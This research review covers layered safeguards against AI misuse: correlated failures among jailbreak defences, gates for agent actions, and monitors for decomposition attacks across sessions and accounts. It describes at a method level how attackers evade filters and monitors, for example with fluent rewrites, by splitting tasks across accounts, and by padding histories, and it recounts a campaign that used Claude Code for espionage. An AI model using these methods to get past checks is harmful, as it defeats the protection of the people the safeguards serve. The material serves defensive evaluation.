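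### How correlation weakens a second layer

Suppose two layers judge the same attacks, and the first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only the product of the miss rates remains. If the layers miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1. For two layers that each miss 10%, the results are:

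| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, more than six times as many attacks get through as we would expect from multiplying the miss rates. The second layer still stops 36% of the attacks that get past the first, so it may be worth having if it needs little computing and turns away few honest users. Layers that make similar mistakes may also refuse many of the same harmless requests, in which case adding the second layer blocks few additional harmless requests.

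When two layers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses (ρ) can be low even if one layer misses every attack the other misses. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 50%, including all those the first misses. The second layer then adds no protection, but ρ is only 0.33.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority answer, so a mistake in one version would do no harm unless other versions shared it. Airbus used a related design in the A310's flap controls, which disconnected if two separately written programs disagreed.

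*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simulated anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

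Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that the study's test statistic implies if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Every common mistake that the researchers had analysed by then involved students from both universities, so the mistakes did not come from one classroom. Some came from the geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that writing several versions of a program is useless. Some advocates of the method still criticised the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the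 Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Switching to another model, agent or programming language did not remove the overlap. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

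Taking a majority vote among three of the programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less when programs made the same mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

### When some attacks are hard for every layer

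Safeguards can fail together even if they have nothing in common, simply because some attacks are hard for all of them to detect. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model of this effect that Eckhardt and Lee first developed for software. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two layers miss an attack x. If the layers err independently on any particular attack, the share that both miss is

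E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer to catch tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each layer misses 80% of the hard attacks and about 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and 6.4% get past both. This matches the result for a correlation of 0.6 above, even though the layers are connected only by facing the same attacks.

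If two layers miss the same attacks because they work in the same way, replacing one with a different kind of detector should help. If the cause is something about the attacks themselves, the replacement may miss them too.

### Three questions about seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable;
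- a token-anomaly filter, which looks for odd strings without using a model;
- a guard classifier, which checks both the prompt and the answer;
- two activation probes, one reading an early layer of the model and one a middle layer;
- a refusal-priming prompt, a standing instruction that makes the model readier to refuse;
- perturbation voting, which takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt.

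They repeated the tests on Llama 2, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The main attack was a genetic search, which puts ordinary sentences in front of a request and keeps recombining the ones that work best. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard from different random starting points.

They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

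- Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard get the same harmful requests past all of them?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompts?
- What gets past the assembled stack when the attacker targets all of it?

Suppose one attacker gets a request for malware past the likelihood filter with a fluent prompt, and another gets the same request past the guard classifier with a garbled one. Both safeguards have failed, but each might have stopped the prompt that beat the other. These failures don't show whether a single prompt could beat both. FAR.AI's staged attack succeeded because its designers could combine disguises they had found separately, but this may not work for every pair of safeguards. Safeguards can also interfere with each other, since a standing instruction changes the answer that an output check evaluates.

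### The same requests

The genetic search got the undefended model to give harmful answers to 74% of the requests. Six of the safeguards barely changed this success rate, leaving it between 65% and 75%. The guard classifier reduced it to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how closely the lists of successful requests matched for each pair of safeguards. Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a large shared weakness.

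To interpret these figures, the researchers also compared repeated attacks on the undefended model. The results had an average correlation of 0.620, even though there were no safeguards that could share a weakness. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, which kept them within the range of the three estimates behind it (0.564 to 0.658). So no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those of repeated attacks on the undefended model. When one of the researchers judged the doubtful answers by hand, the baseline fell to 0.594, and no pair among the six weaker safeguards exceeded it.

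The safeguards still do not fail independently. Their correlation is about 0.6, so multiplying their miss rates would give a badly wrong estimate of how often they all miss an attack. The experiment only found nothing the safeguards have in common that explains the overlap.

Much of the overlap came from the requests, because the undefended model complies with some much more easily than others. Adjusting for this difference reduced the average correlation among the weaker safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method put the share due to the requests at 83%.

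On Llama 2, the comparable share was only 34%. The attack succeeded so rarely there that the baseline varied from 0.171 to 0.504, too much for a useful comparison. After two runs, no pair had exceeded the baseline on either model, but after the third, at least one pair had done so on each. A study that runs each attack only once cannot detect this variation.

### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the safeguards miss the same prompts by running all seven on 800 prompts from their earlier attacks on Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Comparing safeguards that block few or no prompts reveals nothing about how they work, so the researchers recommend including a version with no safeguard in every comparison.

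A safeguard can also block many prompts without giving much protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those would have produced a harmful answer anyway.

Some of the safeguards that failed here work well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a certain garbled string, but none of the fluent ones. The middle-layer probe caught 89% of undisguised harmful requests. Two detectors may therefore complement each other on the attacks a developer has collected, yet both fail against a new one. Many of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against new attacks.

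### The assembled stack

When the attack targeted all seven safeguards together, it succeeded on 2.3% of requests, about the same as the 3% for the guard classifier alone. The guard classifier stopped so many attacks that the researchers could learn little about the other six, so they removed it. The attack then succeeded on 57% of requests against the six together, compared with 65% against the best of them alone. The extra layers helped, but less than half as much as separate attacks on each safeguard would have predicted, since only 47% of requests had got past all six in those tests. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

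Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference between forecast and result to interactions between the layers. Chance may explain much of it, because a search that succeeds once may fail the next time. If two layers did nothing, and attacks on each succeeded on 74% of requests, the formula above, with the baseline correlation of 0.62, would predict that two separate attacks both succeed on only 67%. An attack on both layers together would still succeed on 74%, so the forecast would be too optimistic by 7 percentage points. The forecasts for the four pairs were too optimistic by 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, a developer can measure a stack's strength only by attacking all its layers together.

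Interactions between safeguards are a much better explanation for the stack's excess false refusals. The stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, where the separate tests implied 60, and no safeguard on its own had refused any of the extra 23. The refusal-priming prompt and perturbation voting both change what the model reads, and together they can evidently cause refusals that neither causes alone. The benchmark's harmless prompts are deliberate counterparts to its harmful ones, so a stack like this would probably refuse fewer ordinary requests.

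### A different attack changes the ranking

In the genetic search results, only the guard classifier seemed worth running. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt. This attack typically made 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack |
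|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation voting | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The genetic search adds sentences but leaves the harmful request unchanged, and the guard classifier usually recognises the result as a jailbreak. The rewriting attack changes the request itself until it looks harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the guard classifier is still useful because 81% of these attacks failed against it. But 78% failed against the model with no safeguard, so the classifier seems to have added very little protection. This comparison may slightly understate the classifier's effect, because the search against a safeguard starts from prompts that the search against the bare model produced, which gives the attacker extra chances.

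The refusal-priming prompt did not reduce the success of the genetic search, but it cut that of the rewriting attack by two thirds. It might therefore complement the guard classifier, although the combination was not tested against attacks. Refusal priming also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 8% to 39%, which would be unacceptable in most products.

### Voting over altered copies

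Perturbation voting is meant to get several independent judgements from one model. Robey and colleagues proposed copying a prompt, changing some characters in each copy at random, and having the model answer every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets one of the answers that isn't a refusal. The designers assumed that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording, so most of the altered copies should fail.

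Suppose there are three copies and each has a 20% chance of still working. If the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least two work is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%,

so voting roughly halves the risk. If each copy has an 80% chance of working, the same calculation gives 89.6%, and voting helps the attacker. If the copies always succeed or fail together, voting makes no difference.

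Alotaibi and Ahmed used four copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters swapped. Voting reduced the success rate of the fixed garbled string on Vicuna from 32% to 5%, but the success rate of the genetic search's fluent prompts only from 74% to 65%. A fluent sentence with a few typing errors still means the same thing, so most of the altered copies still work as attacks.

Voting may even have made attacks on Llama 2 more successful. When the researchers tested the prompts that the search had prepared against voting, the model gave harmful answers to 53% with voting and 42% without it. The difference could be due to chance, but voting could also have this effect if altering a prompt sometimes disrupts the model's refusal more than it disrupts the attack.

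### Why strong safeguards are hard to assess

Researchers need enough misses to measure whether two safeguards miss the same attacks. Under the genetic search, the guard classifier missed only about three requests in 100, too few to show a pattern, so the low correlations for pairs that included it (0.01 to 0.11) do not establish that the safeguards miss different attacks. On Llama 2 it missed about one in 100, and the correlation between repeated attacks on it was about −0.01 twice and 0.70 once. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose an old, weakly protected model so that attacks would succeed often enough to study, and they leave open how to assess effective safeguards.

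The problem is worse for commercial pipelines, where even a small correlation matters. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, about one in 10,000 does, a hundred times as many. A developer who tried 10,000 attacks would have a better than one in three chance of seeing no shared miss, and might conclude that the safeguards were independent.

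Anthropic partly avoided this difficulty by comparing how its probe and classifier ranked attacks, which uses every score, not just the misses. But rankings of recorded attacks cannot show what an attacker would find by searching for a weakness that both detectors share.

### Rules and models as gates for agents

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) got clearer results by leaving out adaptive attackers. It tested five gates, which check an agent's proposed action, such as a command to delete a database, before it runs. One gate was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that matches certain actions. The other four were language models, three from Anthropic and one recorded as GPT-5.5. All five judged the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. The table shows two of the pairs of gates.

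| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected shared misses if independent | Actual shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of dangerous actions that every gate misses and g is the geometric mean of the gates' own miss rates. For the two models, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second model was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the model, n is about 2. The other pairs followed the same pattern. A further model from a third company, DeepSeek, shared about as many misses with the other models as Anthropic's models did with each other, so buying the second gate from a different company would not have made the gates independent.

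A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other gates. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, but for each group of three models, it stopped two or three actions that the group had let through.

The results also depended on how Yang counted actions that a gate referred to a human. The GPT-5.5 gate missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, but not the contrast between rules and models.

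Two of the three collections of test actions favoured the rules, because developers had tuned the rule set on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Yang also tried scripts collected by another team. Every gate missed most of them, and the overlap between the rules' and models' misses was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible. On the main collections, the study detected no correlation between the rules' and models' misses, but a formal test could not establish that they were independent.

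Yang notes that anyone who knows the rules could word a dangerous action to avoid all of them. The rules then contribute nothing, and the pair in the table misses at least 10.5% of attacks instead of 1.3%. The likelihood filter failed in the same way when Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack switched from a garbled string to fluent sentences. Adding rules to a model therefore works well against an agent's own mistakes and careless attackers, but a staged attack can bypass the rules first, leaving only the model.

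The language models' overlap may be partly due to how developers train them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that training methods can share weaknesses too. They compared seven alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems behave safely, against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including training on human ratings, share five of the conditions. These include a model learning early on to pretend to have the intended goals, and judging an answer being nearly as hard as writing it. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour methods that fail under different conditions, even if those methods are less reliable on their own. They describe their comparison as exploratory.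 They base it on argument rather than tests, and don't estimate how likely any of the conditions is.

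## Monitoring one user's requests as a whole

Combining different safeguards does little against a decomposition attack if each safeguard judges each request on its own. Stateful monitors also use a user's earlier requests. Researchers have tried monitors that reread the whole conversation at every step, keep a user's most suspicious requests from all conversations, or list what the model has produced for the user so far. All of these assume that the attacker stays in one account.

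### Why a single request gives nothing away

Suppose a school gives its students a chatbot that explains history but refuses to write their essays. One student asks it for a main argument about the French Revolution, then for three pieces of evidence, a sample paragraph and ideas for an ending, and joins the answers into an essay. The chatbot should allow each request, because students who write their own essays ask for the same things.

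An input classifier therefore has to block the question about evidence for both kinds of student or allow it for both. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no improvement in judging the current request can solve this problem.

The student's history can help the monitor tell cheating from honest use. If one honest student in ten asks for any given part, and the requests are unrelated, only one in 10,000 asks for all four, while the cheating student always does. In practice, an honest student who asks for evidence is also more likely to ask about the ending, so a full set of requests is a weaker sign of cheating than this calculation implies. The monitor must also group requests correctly. It may miss an attack if it splits one attacker's requests between two histories, and harmless requests may look like an attack if it merges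 those of unrelated users.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group behind it split its intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible on its own. Anthropic's response included banning the accounts.

Brown and colleagues also measured how much harder the parts of decomposed tasks are to detect than ordinary jailbreaks. They used the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, achieved 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on the parts. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, it achieved 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts.

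### Rereading the conversation

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe a monitor that rereads the conversation in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2025 paper that they presented at ICLR in 2026. When request number t arrives, a small language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability

m(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

that together they serve a harmful goal. The pipeline stops the conversation when the estimate reaches a threshold. For the school's chatbot, the score would be low after the first request and higher by the fourth, when the monitor has all four parts in front of it.

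To test the monitor, the researchers built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 agent, image-generation and question-answering tasks, each with a version broken into harmless-looking parts. The broken-up versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. With carefully written instructions, a small monitor had a 93% defence rate. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Chen and colleagues call defending against these attacks "surprisingly easy" and report that the monitor also held up when attackers mixed in many random tasks and used automated methods to look for weaknesses.

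A smaller workshop paper from 2025, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On 50 agent tasks, the best monitors judged intent correctly up to 86% of the time, but their accuracy fell drastically when the researchers added unrelated tasks. Neither simple changes to the instructions nor more capable models reliably helped.

An independent test from October 2026 mostly supports the optimistic view that monitors can still catch attacks when harmless requests are mixed in. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from DecomposedHarm and turned them into full conversations by having a language model play the agent. Their own rereading monitor, which ran on the open model Gemma 4, caught 95.6% of the harmful conversations while flagging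 no more than 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers put a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones, detection rates for the various monitors they tried on Gemma 4 fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. However, a typical attack of seven requests had only about three harmless ones added, and a patient attacker could add hundreds.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Flagging 10% of harmless conversations would be unacceptable in a product, and the researchers often couldn't get the rate much lower. Their monitors score conversations from 1 to 10, and many harmless conversations received a 10, so no threshold could separate them from attacks with the same score. When false alarms were limited to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, including at least two of the three that involved decomposition attacks.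 Pramod and colleagues also tried nine sets of instructions from Chen and colleagues. Five caught 93–95% of the attacks within the 10% limit, but the four that included worked examples could not meet even that limit.

The dataset also seems easier than the essay example, because a monitor doesn't always have to infer the attacker's goal from innocent-looking parts. A monitor that read only the agent's current message still caught 78% of the attacks, because many of the parts look suspicious once the agent carries them out. In 312 of 512 labelled conversations, the agent did something clearly harmful, such as entering somebody else's account, before the step that completed the attacker's goal.

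The rereading monitor also tended to raise the alarm early. Even at the threshold that gave the best timing, its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 17% of the attacks. Many of the early alarms came just one message before that window, on the request that led to the harmful step, which is no disadvantage to a defender. Others came while the agent was still doing harmless preparatory work. If a pipeline stops conversations that early, a reviewer may find little in the record to show whether the user was an attacker.

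Rereading takes more computing as the conversation grows. A monitor that rereads a 40-message conversation after each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages in total, while a filter that reads each message once reads 40. Using a small model keeps the computing manageable. Pramod and colleagues found that their rereading monitors still had an AUC of at least 0.90 on undiluted attacks when run on a model with only 2 billion parameters.

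### Keeping the most suspicious requests

An attacker can evade a monitor that reads one conversation at a time by spreading requests across several. Brown and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which the attacker uses many separate sessions. They needed questions that a weak model without safeguards can't answer and that the guarded model won't answer directly, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split up the request. Existing tests often failed one of these conditions. Two Claude models, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known test of hazardous knowledge.

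The researchers generated multiple-choice questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, that Claude refused, and that several stronger models willing to answer all answered in the same way. About 1% survived, which left 50 questions on biology. There were another 15 on computer security. They then measured misuse uplift,

Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_attack is the share of questions an attacker gets right with the guarded model's help and r_weak is the share the weak model gets right alone.

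When asked directly, GPT-5 refused almost all the biology questions and answered about 1% correctly. A decomposition attack raised this to 51%, while the best conventional jailbreak reached 19%. The weak model used in the attack did about as well alone as guessing, which would give 25% on four-option questions, so the attack added roughly 25 percentage points over the weak model alone. The uplift also depends on which open models the attacker has. Qwen3-235B got 73% right by itself, and help from GPT-5 did not improve its score.

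The defence keeps a short record for each user:

1. A classifier scores every prompt the user sends, in any session.
2. The service stores the 30 prompts with the highest scores.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts, starting with the most suspicious, and judges whether the user is trying to cause harm.
4. If it decides that the user is, the service denies the user's later requests.

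A simpler monitor would store the latest 30 prompts, but an attacker could push the incriminating ones out with small talk. Suppose the student asks the chatbot 400 questions, eight of them for the essay. If the eight are evenly spread, the latest 30 questions will include fewer than one of the eight on average. A monitor that stored the most suspicious questions instead could in principle keep all eight.

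In practice it would probably keep only some of the harmful prompts. The better single-prompt detector had an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks an average harmful prompt below 24% of the harmless ones. In a history with 392 harmless prompts, about 94 would rank ahead of the harmful one, and there is room for only 30. The defence therefore relies on the parts the attacker disguised least well, and an attacker who made every part equally bland could get around it.

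The record was most useful to a capable reader. With Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for whole users. With the specially trained Llama Guard 3, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The record's main advantage appeared when attackers hid among harmless requests. At settings that caught 90% of the harmful cases, the share of correct flags for single prompts fell from 16% to 0.4% as harmful prompts went from one in ten to one in 400. For the stored record, it stayed between 13% and 19%. (Brown and colleagues label the remaining 81–87% as the false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest users flagged.)

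These simulated honest users were unusually hard to distinguish from attackers because the researchers made their prompts by breaking up WMDP questions. Every honest user was therefore asking about sensitive science or computer security, which few real users do. But a real service probably has a far smaller proportion of attackers than the test did, which would make a larger share of the flags wrong.

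### Counting what the model has produced

In *Magnet* (August 2026), Isak and Dressman describe a detector that reads only the model's answers and the results of its actions, which show what the user has obtained. They argue that requests are the wrong evidence because users can give any reason they like for asking.

Experts first divide each kind of attack into the components that an attacker would need. For each session, a language model marks every component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the results v₁, v₂ and so on into one inventory for the user:

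V = v₁ OR v₂ OR v₃ …

A component counts as present if it appeared in any session. For the essay, the components could be the argument, the evidence, the sample paragraph and the ending. If one session gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and the next gives (0, 1, 0, 0), the inventory is (1, 1, 0, 0), and asking for the evidence again doesn't change it. With a threshold of three quarters, Magnet would flag the student once the sample paragraph also appeared. It would also show a teacher which three parts the student had collected, which is easier to check than a suspicion score alone.

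Isak and Dressman first measured whether spreading an attack across sessions helps the attacker. They tried to get phishing kits and instructions for improvised incendiary devices from nine models. On average, they succeeded 18.7% of the time with a single prompt, 26% when they spread the parts over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate sessions. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably more vulnerable to separate sessions.

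They then compared Magnet with two other detectors on a balanced set of 336 test cases. One judged each session separately, and the other picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, much as Brown and colleagues do. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates, assuming half the cases were attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.

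| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, of 168 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly helped. But Magnet caught only five more attacks than the 20-message detector and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

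Isak and Dressman's best evidence for their design, Magnet, comes from a test in which the attacker floods the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But with 15 copies, the 20-message detector did better, catching 71% against Magnet's 62%. Removing near-identical messages might fix much of the 20-message detector's weakness to flooding. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the detectors, although Isak and Dressman had argued that it would hurt the 20-message design.

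Magnet's six false alarms amount to a rate of 3.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The harmless cases were a mix of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so some of the false alarms may have flagged people a service would want to notice. The attackers in the test didn't adapt to the detector. Both kinds of attack belonged to categories that the experts had listed, and Magnet cannot detect attacks outside the listed categories.

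An inventory that never shrinks also becomes less informative the longer somebody uses the service. Suppose an attack has four components, and an honest user has a 1% chance each month of receiving any given one for an innocent reason. If the chances are independent, about one honest user in 6,000 will have all four after a year, and about one in 24 after five years. The service could delete old entries, but an attacker could then avoid detection by waiting for earlier entries to be deleted before requesting more components.

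### One attacker among 100,000 users

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, and the monitor catches every attacker and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. Among 100,000 users, it flags the one attacker and about 100 honest people, so only about 1% of its flags are right. In general, if a share π of users are malicious, and the monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of honest users, the share of correct flags is

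P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If the monitor caught only 75% of attackers, as Magnet did in its test, it would flag about 133 honest users for each attacker it caught.

Nobody outside the large services can say what π is. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating the prevalence of attacks spread over sessions would require access to private logs. The table gives the number of honest users flagged for each malicious one, assuming the monitor catches every attacker.

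| False alarm rate | One user in 1,000 malicious | One user in 100,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3.6% | 36 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |

A service could focus on users whose requests touch on a dangerous subject. Attackers are presumably more common in that group, which moves the service towards the middle column, but the group's honest users are also harder to tell from attackers.

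The published tests are too small to show whether a monitor achieves a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if Magnet had flagged none of its 168 harmless cases, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 harmless histories with no false alarms, and they would have to resemble the histories of the service's own users. Pramod and colleagues had 525 harmless conversations for evaluation, all written by a model.

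The share of honest users wrongly flagged also depends on the period measured. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users each month will flag about 1.2% of them at least once in a year, if its errors are independent from month to month.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a slower model reviews the 101 flagged users and confirms the flags on 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users. On average, 0.9 attackers and one honest user remain, so nearly half the remaining flags are correct. The real share would probably be lower, because the questions that led the monitor to flag a vaccine researcher may well lead the second model to do the same.

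### What a flag justifies

Whether a service should act on a flag depends on how the action affects the people it wrongly flags. Let H be the harm that an action would prevent if the user is malicious, and C the harm that it would do to an honest user. The action is worthwhile if

P × H > (1 − P) × C.

When P is 1%, H must be more than 99 times C. Running a better classifier on the user's next few requests easily meets this condition, because an honest user would hardly notice. Suspending the account can make someone lose a week's work or interrupt a company's product, so it needs much stronger evidence.

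Helping to prevent a biological attack may matter far more than 99 suspended accounts, but a service can often prevent the same harm with less disruption to honest users. It could refuse further detailed answers on the dangerous subject, or have a less capable model answer those questions, and leave the rest of the account alone. The user-level defence that Brown and colleagues tested is harsher, because it denies all of a flagged user's later requests. Only 13–19% of its flags were correct, so it would shut out four to seven honest users for every attacker, even with the test's high proportion of attackers.

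Human review is feasible if the monitor is accurate enough. On a service with 100 million users, a 0.1% false alarm rate and one attacker in 100,000 would produce about 101,000 flags. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them would occupy eight or nine full-time reviewers for a year. At Magnet's measured false alarm rate of 3.6%, it would take about 300 reviewers. Ten minutes is probably too short to judge someone's virology questions.

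Reviewers also need records to read. They can see what the user asked in the 30 stored prompts, but from Magnet's inventory they can learn only which components the user received, unless the service also keeps the answers. Storing less protects users' privacy but makes it harder to clear an honest person. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* proposes another detector, which searches old requests for ones that share a hidden goal. The paper warns that keeping and searching these histories raises questions of consent, access and auditing, and offers the method only for monitoring and triage.

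Review is also slow. An attacker who collects components over several weeks gives reviewers time to respond, but an agent can finish a harmful task in minutes, and nobody can recall stolen data. A service could pause an agent's suspicious action until someone reviews it. However, a pause or suspension gives attackers feedback that a silent review does not.

### Researchers with good reasons to ask

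False alarms are unlikely to fall evenly on honest users. Suppose 1% of honest users work on subjects such as infectious disease or computer security, and all the false alarms fall on them. An overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% would then mean that the monitor flags one in ten of these specialists, most of whom do work that involves preventing such attacks.

Sun and colleagues therefore measure two groups of harmless requests separately. If a share s of harmless requests ask for the same things as the parts of an attack, the share of all harmless requests that the service blocks is

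B = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂,

where b₁ is the share blocked among these similar requests and b₂ the share blocked among the rest. If s is 1%, b₁ is 10% and b₂ is zero, B is only 0.1%, which looks excellent to everyone except the specialists. Sun and colleagues set separate limits for their own tests, of 1% for b₁ and 0.5% for b₂. A developer could report false alarms among users in the same way.

Magnet could especially disadvantage some of these users because it doesn't take their stated reasons into account. A company training its staff to recognise phishing needs a convincing email and a fake login page, just as a criminal does. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this and propose measuring intent separately, so that each organisation can decide how much weight to give it.

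A developer could also verify where specialists work and set a higher threshold for their accounts. That would reduce false alarms for people at universities and large companies, but not for students or independent researchers, and it would give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. Specialists who keep triggering the monitor may move to open models that nobody monitors, and attackers could do the same. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that specialists would lose little on some questions by switching.

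## Linking activity across accounts

A monitor that keeps one record per user has little evidence of an attack if the attacker uses a different account for each part of the task. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected in September 2025, that ran through several accounts. In it, a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They used their own software to hand out small, legitimate-looking tasks and collect the results from many sessions.

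Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic found the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic is less specific, and says that the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection and that investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Ten days is a long time for an attack in which Claude, at its busiest, carried out several operations per second. Brown and colleagues wanted to link related requests from different accounts while an attack was still under way. The per-user record they had tested in 2025 could not do this, because it relied on each attacker keeping a stable account.

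### Adding up weak suspicion

The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A small language model reads the current conversation and scores it for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, e. Conversations about similar things get similar lists.
3. The system compares e with the centre c of every existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from all users. It adds the conversation to the cluster with the highest similarity e·c, or starts a new cluster if even the highest is below a threshold.
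4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. When the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold T, and each is above a minimum, the system calls a second monitor. It also does so when a request is suspicious by itself but not enough for an outright refusal.
5. The second monitor reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

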